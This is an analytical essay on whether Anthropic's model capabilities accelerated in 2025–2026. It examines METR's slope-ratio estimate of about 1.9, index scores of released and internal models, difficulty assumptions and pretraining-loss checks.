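Anthropic refits the whole index for each card, so these scores don't form a single series. Mythos 5 fell from 161.3 points in the June fit to 159.5 in the September fit. Opus 5 has 160.7 points in the September fit, more than a point behind Mythos 5.1, though it seems slightly ahead when scores are compared across cards.

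Anthropic placed Opus 4.8 between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, so it set no record and the ratios did not change. Mythos 5 was the first model to enter the calculation after Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 states that Mythos 5 was above the old trend by about as much as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic concluded that its models were still on the trend they had followed since Claude 3 Opus, only shifted upward, and that this was inconsistent with gains that compound from model to model. The scores support this, since Mythos 5 was 2.4 points ahead of Mythos Preview after 63 days, which is 13.8 points a year and almost exactly the old pace.

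The June card gives no new ratio in its text, although there was a new record to include. Its chart shows only the old trend and how far the newest models are above it. This makes it easier to tell a single jump from a lasting acceleration, because a two-part line shows any jump as a steeper slope. The table below continues the simplified calculation, assuming that Anthropic jumped ahead by 5.8 points with Mythos Preview and then returned to exactly its old pace.

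| Last model included | Ratio with breakpoint at Opus 4.6 | Ratio with breakpoint at Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Mythos 5 (June) | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | 2.0 | 1.7 |

In this example, the pace is normal after the jump, yet five months later the ratio is still between 1.7 and 2.0. The ratio correctly shows that Anthropic gained more than usual over the whole period, but it is a poor guide to how fast the next model will improve.

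In July, Opus 5 became the first Opus model above the old trend and had the highest score so far. Anthropic considered it statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5 and left it out of the ratio as a model that had not advanced the frontier. In September, Anthropic inconsistently called Opus 5 its "previous frontier." Leaving Opus 5 out probably did not hide any acceleration, because it scored less than a point above Mythos 5 and including it would have made the later slope flatter. Anthropic again saw no further change of slope but called the evidence inconclusive.

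By September Anthropic was more confident, and described Mythos Preview's jump as "a one-time event" that had raised the whole trend without making later progress faster. Mythos 5.1 was 2.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 after 84 days, a pace of 11 points a year. The two gains from April to September add up to 4.9 points, whereas twice the old pace would have produced about 11. Each score is uncertain by several points and the two gains come from different fits, but a six-point shortfall is fairly strong evidence against a doubled pace among the models Anthropic released in those months.

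Anthropic's account of AI's role also changed over the year. In June it wrote that AI had meaningfully accelerated its work, mostly in engineering, but that the speed-up was "well short" of a sustained doubling of its pace. In July it wrote "short" instead of "well short." In September it called the internal use of recent models a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress, but still saw no clear signs of dramatic acceleration beyond that rate. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again reported no sustained doubling due to AI.

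The September card also mentions two internal models that Anthropic had no plans to release, but its discussion of AECI includes no values for them. If they were ahead of Mythos 5.1, a trend through the released models would miss the most recent gains. Anthropic warned that its indicators lag, which would make a very recent acceleration hard to measure. For its assessment, METR also received benchmark scores for unreleased internal models.

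## How METR compared the two periods and reached 1.9

METR used the same basic method as Anthropic, dividing the slope after a breakpoint by the slope before it. But METR had a full year of models after the breakpoint, whereas Anthropic had little more than four months in April. METR could also include models that Anthropic had not released.

### Which models and which dates

The earlier period begins in March 2024, when Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus. The released models on METR's graph belong to the mid-sized Sonnet line, the larger Opus line and, since April 2026, the still larger Mythos line. The graph also shows recent internal models, which METR labels Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, along with early versions of Model 3 and Mythos Preview.

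METR dated unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees could first use them. This makes sense for a study of whether AI speeds up research, because a model can help with research from that day on, even if it is never released.

### A line with one bend

The breakpoint, October 2025, falls between the launches of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September and Claude Opus 4.5 in November. After METR's report came out, nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began that year, that Anthropic's best models started to gain points about twice as fast on Epoch's public index in late 2025. This change is visible without AECI or internal models, although nostalgebraist calls the data sparse and noisy. The public index relies far less on Anthropic's private tests, so it gives METR's choice of date some independent support.

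If T is the breakpoint and t is any other date, a line with one bend has the form

score = a + b₁(t − T) before October 2025,

score = a + b₂(t − T) from October 2025 on.

Here a is the line's level at the breakpoint, b₁ is the slope before it and b₂ is the slope after it. The fit finds the three values that bring the line as close as possible to the scores overall, and the slope ratio is b₂ divided by b₁. Since a is the same in both formulas, the two parts of the line meet at the breakpoint, even if the slope changes there.

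The ratio is therefore especially sensitive to the scores near the bend. If those scores are too low, the bend is too low, which makes the earlier slope too shallow and the later one too steep. Lowering the bend by one point, with both ends of the line fixed, would raise METR's ratio from 1.9 to about 2.0.

### From points per year to "two years in one"

In a comment on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) puts the later slope on METR's graph at 29 points a year. Dividing that by 1.9 gives an earlier slope of about 15.3 points a year.

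Both numbers are close to the 15.5 and 28.8 that Anthropic found in April with its breakpoint at Opus 4.5, but METR's rest on more than the jump of one model, Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had returned to its old pace after that jump, each new model would have lowered the ratio, but the ratio was still about 1.9 seven months later.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate implies Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in the last year, measured at its earlier pace. The line rises 29 points between October 2025 and October 2026. At the earlier pace of 15.3 points a year, the same rise would have taken 1.9 years, or about 23 months. Anthropic therefore reached a level in October 2026 that its old trend would have reached in September 2027. The 95% interval for the year's progress runs from 18 to 34 months at the earlier pace.

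"Progress" here means how far the models moved on the index. It doesn't imply that Anthropic's staff did two years' research in one, or that the models became twice as useful.

### What the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers

According to Brinsa, the interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. The usual way to compute such an interval is to draw a new score for every model from within its margin of error, refit the line and record the ratio. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios form the interval.

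If the earlier slope is 15.3 points a year, a ratio of 1.5 means a later slope of 23 and a ratio of 2.8 means 43. For the true ratio to be 1.5, the scores at the end of the year would have to be about six points too high, assuming the level at the bend is correct. For there to be no acceleration, they would have to be almost 14 points too high. dprkay says the pattern might just be noise because the error bars are very big. An error of 14 points would be large even compared with those error bars, but it is more plausible if the scores of all the newest models depend on the same few hard tests, since their errors would then go in the same direction.

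The interval extends much further above 1.9 than below it, partly because the ratio is calculated by dividing by the earlier slope. If the true earlier slope were three points lower, the ratio would rise by almost 0.5, but if it were three points higher, the ratio would fall by only 0.3. The newest models may also contribute, because their scores have larger margins of error upward than downward. In September, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a margin of 3.8 points downward and 7.0 upward.

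The interval rests on the assumption that METR chose the right models, breakpoint and shape of line. Lorica notes that other choices give ratios as low as 1.1, which is well outside the interval. So "95%" doesn't mean that the true speed-up has a 95% chance of being between 1.5 and 2.8.

### Why the internal models pointed to a lasting change

In April, a single jump and a lasting change of slope would have looked almost the same. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend in Anthropic's analysis. If the slope had increased from 15.3 to 29 points a year in October, the new line would have been 6.9 points above the old trend by April. After that, the gap should stay the same if there was only a jump, but grow by more than a point a month and reach 12.6 points by September if the slope had changed for good.

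Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could argue for one step at Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise, but that the internal models rule this out. He adds that the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in Anthropic's system card for one of its small Haiku models, to about 1.9. A ratio of 1.7 had been weak evidence for a lasting change, because a single jump followed by the old pace could also have produced it.

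The internal models didn't contribute equally. Model 2, which appeared in a risk report that Anthropic published in August, was only 1.5 AECI points ahead. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, equates this lead with about a month of progress. According to dprkay, Model 2 and the early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models on METR's graph and are 1.6 to 1.7 points above them, a lead dprkay equates with three weeks. The conversions differ because a point took longer to gain at the old pace than at the new one.

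Points so close to a public model hardly change the slope. The case against a single jump therefore depends mostly on the final Model 3 and on Model 4. dprkay guesses that Model 4 belongs to the Mythos line, partly because it scores so well.

AECI may also understate what Model 2 can do. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic chose not to give Model 2 broad general skills because of its purpose. If so, a model that is unusually good at speeding up research would look almost ordinary on the index.

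The dating rule, on the other hand, makes the later slope steeper. Employees tend to get a model before customers do, and Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before the launch. An unreleased model dated by employee access therefore appears some weeks earlier than it would have as a product, and the internal models all belong to the later period. If such a model reached employees a year after the breakpoint and was 29 points above the level at the breakpoint, dating it 42 days later would reduce the implied pace from 29 points a year to 26, and the ratio to 1.7. The effect on the whole fit must be smaller, because the released models keep their launch dates and also help to determine the line, but some of the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 may still come from the dates.

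The internal models also don't rule out a jump combined with a milder change of slope. dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways and accepts that METR has refuted a jump with no change of slope. But a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the data quite well. The ratio was 1.69 when the new slope started ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to benefit from the model. dprkay hypothesizes that the pace is now about double the old one but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

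This seems a more serious alternative to METR's reading than the single jump. If Mythos Preview brought both a jump and faster progress, METR's 1.9 mixes the two. But the size of the Mythos models can't be the whole explanation. When dprkay left them out, the remaining recent models improved even faster, at 34.8 points a year. dprkay suspects this was partly because the Opus models were catching up by learning from Mythos's output.

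### The scores Anthropic published in December

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's scores up to November, including those of three internal models, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI companies use pretraining loss to help limit their progress. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text at the end of pretraining (lower is better). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the values on the charts in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), and these can be used to compare METR's line with later scores.

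The two lines in the table start from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had 130 points in June 2024. One rises by 15.3 points a year throughout, and the other speeds up to 29 points a year in October 2025.

| Month (2026) | Old pace throughout | METR's two slopes | Released model | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 160.6 | 169.7 | Fable 5: 169.9 | – |
| August | 163.2 | 174.6 | Fable 5.1: 174.6 | 175.8 |
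| September | 164.4 | 177.0 | Opus 5.5: 177.4 | 181.8 |
| November | 167.0 | 181.8 | Fable 5.2: 179.4 | 186.3 |

The released models follow METR's line closely until September, but METR had access to Anthropic's scores for those months, so this is not an independent test. The November models are a better test because METR's work at the company ended on 29 October. Fable 5.2 is 2.4 points below the line and the internal model is 4.5 points above it, and both are far above the old trend.

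A model's release date can also determine whether it falls above or below the line. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 in November, but 机器之心 at one point describes it as a September model. With a September date, it would be 2.4 points above the line instead of 2.4 below.

The pace since the summer depends heavily on which models are compared. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, Anthropic gained 9.5 points in five months, or 23 a year, which is 1.5 times the old pace. From Fable 5 to the internal model of November, it gained 16.4 points, or 39 a year. The second comparison overstates the pace because it starts with a product and ends with a model that is still ahead of the products. Comparing only internal models avoids this problem. They gained 4.5 points between September and November, close to the 4.8 predicted by METR's later slope and well above the 2.6 predicted by the earlier one. However, a difference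 of two points is smaller than the margin of error of either score.

Epoch's public index gives a similar result for the released models. Fable 5 scored 162.5 points and Fable 5.2 scored 174, a rise of about 28 points a year between their launches. If Epoch's revisions in the meantime added three points to Fable 5.2's score, the same amount GPT-6 Astra gained between two analyses, the pace was closer to 20 points a year.

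Pretraining loss provides a check that doesn't depend on benchmark difficulty. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, about 0.021 a year. By November, the newest internal model had reached 0.225, a pace of 0.043 a year. The loss therefore fell about twice as fast after Mythos Preview as before, which is hard to explain with a single jump in April.

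The match with METR's "about twice" is partly luck, though. Kaplan stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, and loss can stay the same while models improve considerably. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its two successors all had a loss of 0.279, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 140.5. 机器之心 also cites a METR analysis in which OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times faster since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration in its ECI scores.

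The December scores for the newer models are much higher than those in Anthropic's earlier system cards. In the September card, Mythos 5 had 159.5 points and Mythos 5.1 had 162.0. Their counterparts with more safeguards, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, now have 169.9 and 174.6. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still has 130, so the upper part of the scale has stretched. The gap between the 5 and 5.1 models has grown from 2.5 to 4.7 points, which raises the pace between their launches from 11 points a year to 20. This considerably weakens the September scores' apparent evidence for a one-time jump.

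METR probably worked with scores close to the December ones, because its slopes fit only the wider scale. The slopes imply a rise of about 46 points between June 2024 and the launch of Mythos 5.1, but on the September scale Mythos 5.1 was only 32 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Different tests or better test settings could have caused the change. 机器之心 notes that the Claude models ran in their best internal configuration. If Anthropic added harder tests that better distinguish between strong models, the new scale is more accurate than the old one. But if the program overestimates the difficulty of new tests, as Ho and colleagues think it tends to do, the later slope is too steep and part of the 1.9 comes from that error.

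The new scores are also about five points above the upper limits that Anthropic's earlier cards gave for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. If METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 rests on similar margins, it is probably too narrow even for the one kind of error it covers.

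## How far the result moves when the analysis changes

METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 allows for errors in the models' scores but takes the rest of the analysis as given. METR also changed parts of the analysis and recalculated the ratio. The table also includes three values from other people.

| Version of the analysis | Slope ratio | Who calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 | METR |
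| Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 | METR |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | METR |
| Released Claude models only | about 1.7 | Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz |
| A jump at Mythos Preview and a new slope | 1.63 | dprkay |
| The same, with the new slope starting ten weeks later | 1.69 | dprkay |

Every version gives a ratio above 1, so the acceleration never quite disappears. At 1.1, though, hardly any of it is left.

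### How the assumed difficulty of tasks changes the ratio

The estimated speed-up varies most with the assumptions about difficulty, from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives METR tried fit the data about equally well. A speed-up of 1.1 would mean that in the year from October 2025 Anthropic made about 13 months of progress at its old pace, while 2.9 would mean almost three years' worth.

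The ECI's scoring formula implicitly makes such an assumption. If a model solves exactly those tasks in a benchmark that are below its own level, its score is the share of tasks below that level, so the curve of scores against capability also describes how task difficulty is distributed. The logistic curve that Ho and colleagues use implies that most tasks are close to the middle, with equal numbers of unusually easy and unusually hard ones. But real benchmarks can be lopsided. For example, a collection of software bugs may include a long tail of very hard ones, and a school exam may include a long tail of trivial questions.

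The next table shows how many index points a model gains on an invented benchmark under four assumed curves, all equally steep at a score of 50%. The lopsided curves are Gumbel distributions, a standard choice for data with one long tail.

| Assumed spread of task difficulty | From 10% to 50% | From 50% to 90% | From 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tail of easy tasks | 17.4 | 11.1 | 6.4 |
| Bell curve | 13.6 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
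| Logistic curve, as in the ECI | 14.6 | 14.6 | 16.0 |
| Long tail of hard tasks | 11.1 | 17.4 | 21.7 |

Suppose a company's best model rose from 10% to 50% in one year and from 50% to 90% in the next. With the bell curve or the logistic curve, the company improved at a constant pace. With a long tail of hard tasks, it improved 1.6 times as fast in the second year as in the first, and with a long tail of easy tasks, 0.64 times as fast. Nobody can tell from this benchmark alone which curve is right, because that would take a separate measure of the model's capability. Results on other benchmarks help, since the same capability values have to explain all of them, but evidently not enough if most of METR's alternatives fit about equally well.

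The last column shows why the later slope moves more than the earlier one. For a rise from 90% to 99%, the largest gain is more than three times the smallest, compared with about 1.6 times in the other two columns. Older Claude models had middling scores on many tests, while the newest score near the top on most of them. Bot Mutiny reports METR's caveat that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. A different assumption about difficulty can therefore move the newest models by many more points than the older ones.

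Faulty questions have a similarly uneven effect. When Epoch AI looked for acceleration across the industry, it corrected scores on WeirdML, the test of unusual machine-learning problems, for lucky guesses and for questions where full marks are out of reach:

corrected score = (raw score − guessing rate) / (highest possible score − guessing rate)

The correction counts any negative result as zero. On a benchmark with no guessing, a highest possible score of 98% and a steepness of 0.15, it changes a raw score of 97% to 99% and a raw score of 50% to 51%. This raises the stronger model by about seven index points and the weaker one by 0.3. Uncorrected mistakes in the tests could therefore make the later slope too shallow, so not all errors at the top of the scale inflate METR's ratio.

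METR's time horizon depends on a similar assumption, that each doubling of human working time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty changes with working time. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily with each doubling elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a company's time horizon rose by those two steps in successive years, its progress would appear constant on METR's usual chart but would have sped up a great deal when measured by difficulty.

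Fithian could estimate this because METR has results for individual tasks, whereas the ECI method uses one average per benchmark. Anthropic runs its own internal tests and presumably keeps the individual results, so a fit that used them might rule out some of METR's alternatives. There is little time to do this, however. Two weeks after the assessment, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study of public models whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure."

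The main value of 1.9 comes from the ECI's standard curve. That is a sensible default because Epoch AI had published the method before anyone applied it to this question, but METR's fits give little reason to prefer it to most of the alternatives. The two ends of the range may deserve less weight than the middle. METR says only that most of the alternatives fit about as well, so some must fit worse. If the alternative that gives 1.1 is one of those, the lowest credible value is above 1.1.

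### Why other developers' models lower the ratio to 1.4

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The real speed-up is probably closer to 1.4 if the earlier scores were too low, but 1.9 could still be right for Anthropic if other companies tuned their models more.

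A fairly small error in the earlier scores could lower the ratio from 1.9 to 1.4. If the trend line were four points higher at the October 2025 breakpoint and its ends stayed where they are, the earlier slope would rise from 15.3 to 17.8 points a year and the later one would fall from 29 to 25. If the scores of all the Claude models before the breakpoint were too low by the same amount, the error would have to be almost eight points to lower the ratio as much. An error of four points is quite plausible. On the public index, a more generous allowance for reasoning raised the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic launched just before the breakpoint, by 4.4 points.

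Tuning means training a model on problems that resemble well-known tests, so that it does better on those tests than on new problems of the same difficulty. If Anthropic's competitors did more of this than Anthropic did, their models would look more capable than they are. That would distort METR's combined calculation, either because the trend includes those models or because their results make some tests look easier than they are. Even then, Anthropic could have favored its own tests by training for the skills it measures internally while paying little attention to public benchmarks.

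Alternatively, all the scores may be correct. nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models had already begun improving about twice as fast on the public index in 2024, when Anthropic's had not. A trend through everyone's models would therefore have a faster baseline, so the same pace in 2026 would give a lower ratio.

A different baseline probably also explains much of why Mythos Preview was far above trend on AECI in April but on trend in Ramez Naam's chart on the public scale. Different tests can't explain the disagreement, because both results used the same scores from Anthropic, as a reader of Todd's post pointed out. Naam had only converted the scores to the public scale to compare Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google.

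Testing Claude and competing models from 2024, 2025 and 2026 on new, private problems could show whether tuning or understated scores explain METR's 1.4. No developer could have trained the older models for these problems. If Claude models from all three years did better than competitors with the same index value, tuning probably raised the competitors' index values more than Claude's. If only the Claude models from before October 2025 did better than expected from their index values, Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. Anthropic could more easily rerun its old models on the existing tests with the settings it uses today. If the models from late 2025 scored about four points higher, that would be enough to explain the gap.

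### A jump, a steeper line or both

METR's line changes slope in October 2025 but has no jump. The scores could also have jumped once, when Mythos Preview appeared, or jumped and then risen faster. If M is the date of Mythos Preview and J is the size of the jump, the combined version is

score = a + b₁(t − M) before Mythos Preview,

score = a + J + b₂(t − M) from Mythos Preview on.

If b₂ equals b₁, this becomes a single jump with no change in pace. Epoch AI fitted a similar set of shapes to the industry's trend, including a single line, a line with a bend, a shift in level with a new slope, and several curves. It also varied which models counted, using only models that beat every earlier one in one version and the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in another.

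The scores that Anthropic published in December show that the released models are little help in choosing between the shapes. The table gives each model's lead over the old trend of 15.3 points a year, and the lead expected under each shape. The predictions for a change of slope come from METR's line. The other two shapes include a jump, sized to match the released models on average. The jump is 11.5 points if the old pace continued afterwards, and 7.9 points if the new slope was 1.63 times the old one.

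| Month (2026) | Jump only | Change of slope only | Jump and milder change of slope | Released model | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 11.5 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 9.3 | – |
| August | 11.5 | 11.4 | 11.1 | 11.4 | 12.6 |
| September | 11.5 | 12.6 | 11.9 | 13.0 | 17.4 |
| November | 11.5 | 14.8 | 13.5 | 12.4 | 19.3 |

All three shapes come within 2.5 points of every released model's score, which is less than the margin of error of a single score. These scores alone therefore can't rule out any of the three.

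The September and November internal models are above all three predictions. They are 5.9 and 7.8 points above the single-jump prediction, and 4.8 and 4.5 points above METR's line. The growing distance from the single-jump prediction is evidence against it. But the evidence comes from two models, and an internal model is usually ahead of the products on sale at the time, so part of that distance would exist even at a constant pace.

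Leaving out the internal models changes the ratio much less. If the later slope starts from the old trend in October 2025, the released models in the table give a ratio of about 1.85, and all the models give 2.0. That gap is roughly the same size as the one between Anthropic's earlier value of 1.7 and METR's 1.9. The internal models therefore matter mainly for deciding whether the faster pace will last.

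The commenter dprkay fitted the two versions with a jump to points read off a chart, so the second decimal in 1.63 and 1.69 means little. Both fits also leave out the mid-sized Sonnet models. The combined shape has one more adjustable value than METR's line, so its good fit is less impressive than it looks.

dprkay's main reason for assuming a jump is that Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7. The obvious cause would be an exceptionally large training run. METR, however, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. dprkay first took this as METR's reason for not fitting a jump, but then realized that it might apply only to the change of slope. Another possibility dprkay raises is that Mythos Preview received as much compute as the old trend predicted, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 received much less. Mythos Preview would then look like a jump partly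 because the models around it were small.

A new model's help with research takes time to show up, so a fit in which the slope changes exactly at Mythos Preview has awkward timing. dprkay thinks this fit works only if Opus 4.5 started the acceleration, which is why the other fit includes a delay.

dprkay also suspects that the index may have a bias toward straight lines, because benchmark designers respond to better models with harder tests and developers respond to the new tests. If so, the fact that two straight segments fit well says little about whether progress was really steady within each period.

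METR's line and the combined shape give similar forecasts. If nothing changes, METR's line reaches about 208 points in October 2027 and the combined shape about 203, a difference that the error in a single model's score could hide. A single jump followed by the old pace would lead to only about 192.

### From 1.9 to "about twice"

The checks support an acceleration much better than they support the value of 1.9. The single-value alternatives in the first table are all lower, between 1.4 and 1.7. They are not independent, and dprkay's values describe only the pace after the jump, so they leave out part of the year's gain. Even so, the published numbers alone are good reason to choose a central estimate nearer 1.7. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 may also be too narrow. If METR changed only one part of the analysis at a time, an assumption that gives 1.1 for Claude models might give less than 1 with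 all developers' models included.

METR nevertheless settled on an estimate of about 2, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3. The lower end is higher than in the range from the difficulty assumptions, and the upper end is almost the same. Evidence outside these checks, much of it redacted, must have made METR more confident that the speed-up was substantial. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its full case is stronger than the one it could publish.

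One piece of that evidence is partly visible. In August, Anthropic gave METR a private version of a risk report, and according to Brinsa, METR calculated from the report's figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. This is useful support unless the indicator depends on the same benchmarks as AECI, in which case it has the same weaknesses. A reader who gives no weight to the hidden evidence should therefore put the speed-up somewhat below METR's "about twice", and take a value as low as 1.3 more seriously than METR did.

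## Whether Anthropic sped up or caught up

METR acknowledges that a ratio of 1.9 can come from a fast recent year or from a slow period before it. If Anthropic was late to adopt something its competitors already had, part of the rise since October 2025 is Anthropic catching up.

On the public index, the size of the speed-up depends on which earlier period is used for comparison. In Epoch AI's September data, Anthropic gained 15.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in early 2024 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The pace then fell to 8.6 points a year until Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and rose to 22.4 from there to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That latest pace is 1.7 times the average for the whole earlier period, 12.9 points a year, but only 1.4 times the pace before the slowdown. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic averaged 16.1 points a year, slightly more than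 the 15.5 before the slowdown.

That last comparison is a little unfair, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above the trend of its time, and progress measured from an unusually good model looks slow. AECI also shows less sign of a slow stretch. It puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet 10.5 points ahead of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet released eight months earlier, a rate of 15.4 points a year. That is almost exactly METR's slope for the whole baseline, so a marked slowdown afterwards is unlikely.

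### The industry's change of pace in 2024

Reasoning models learned to work through problems at length mostly by reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks for rewards. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how companies turned to large amounts of reinforcement learning after making little further progress in scaling up pretraining.

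OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* divides the data by date instead and finds that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024. It warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. METR's time horizon also began growing 40% faster in October 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

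The April 2024 date for the bend is compatible with a jump in scores five months later, when reasoning models arrived. The fitted line can bend but can't jump, so it would place the bend too early if scores jumped. In September 2024, o1-mini was about four points ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best new model without reasoning that month. Two lines with slopes of 6 and 14 points a year that are four points apart in September cross half a year earlier, in March, which is close to the April date.

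Epoch AI tested the change more thoroughly in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, published in April 2026. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a version of the machine-learning test described earlier. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, checked how well the curve predicted the following six months, then moved the date forward and repeated this.

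On three of the measures, two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, with progress best fitted by a single straight line. It gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setting. That could explain the steady pace, but Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change.

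### The argument that Anthropic was late

In November, nostalgebraist attributed the industry's change in 2024 to OpenAI, whose models began improving faster, overtook the others and stayed in front for a while, so that the industry's trend was almost the same as OpenAI's. Anthropic's best models did not start improving faster until late 2025. Their rate of improvement also increased by a factor of about two, and their trend was roughly a straight line before and after the change. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either change, so it was also faster after both, and it took the lead.

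Many people credit coding agents with the 2025 change, but nobody had explained the 2024 change that way, because agents were not good enough then. Each company doubled its pace once, but as nostalgebraist points out, the frontier as a whole has not doubled its pace twice. The later change may therefore be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic about a year after OpenAI.

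Epoch's scores allow a rough check. The table gives the average pace between pairs of models.

| Company | From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 2.2 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini (September 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 14.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 16.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (early 2024) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 12.9 |
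| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 22.4 |

These figures support the claim that each company had one large change, but they make it harder to believe both had the same one. Before late 2025, Anthropic was already improving almost as fast as OpenAI did with reasoning models. GPT-4's score is uncertain enough that OpenAI's early pace could have been 7 points a year instead of 2.2, but even 7 is well below Anthropic's 12.9. If OpenAI's method was all Anthropic lacked, adopting it should have brought Anthropic to about OpenAI's pace. Instead, Anthropic went on to improve at least a third faster than that.

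OpenAI may also have sped up a second time. If its record is split at GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 instead of at GPT-5 two months earlier, the pace rises from 12.8 points a year to 21.1, nearly the same change as Anthropic's and in the same month. That would suggest a common cause, such as better AI tools at both companies. But the evidence is fragile, because extending the later period to GPT-5.6 Sol in July lowers its pace from 21.1 points a year to about 14.

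### First use or large scale

Anthropic had a reasoning model by February 2025, only five months after OpenAI, and this is the fact that fits nostalgebraist's argument least. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training, partly because Anthropic called it an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The charts that Kaplan published in December support this, since they show the same pretraining loss for both models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 7.5 points higher on the public index than the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released four months earlier. Anthropic's jump from reasoning therefore came in the middle of METR's baseline period and made the baseline faster.

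The argument could still hold if the amount of reinforcement learning matters more than the date of its first use. A company can start with a little reinforcement learning after pretraining and expand it until it takes up much of the training budget. Anthropic may have introduced reasoning early in 2025 and scaled it up only toward the end of the year. However, *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* concludes that scaling up reinforcement learning probably made progress in 2025 somewhat faster than the trend, without causing a massive break from it.

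METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but this may not rule out a late scale-up of reinforcement learning. Suppose a company's total training compute triples in a year, as it did the year before, while the share for reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 40%. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 24-fold, even though total compute grows no faster than before. METR's statement covers this case only if it refers to each kind of training separately, not just to the total.

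### Different causes at different times

METR thinks that factors other than AI probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, so its account allows for a late scale-up at the start of the acceleration. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before the Mythos announcement, estimates that AI was speeding up research engineering about 1.4-fold at the start of 2026. Cotra calculates that AI would have to speed up research labor four- to ninefold to double the overall pace. If both estimates are even roughly right, AI can't have caused most of the change in October 2025.

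METR's report also quotes an Anthropic researcher, identified as L, who favors a non-AI factor as the explanation for the speed-up. dprkay noticed that Anthropic had redacted the factor's name. It could be reinforcement learning, or just as easily something nobody outside the company has thought of.

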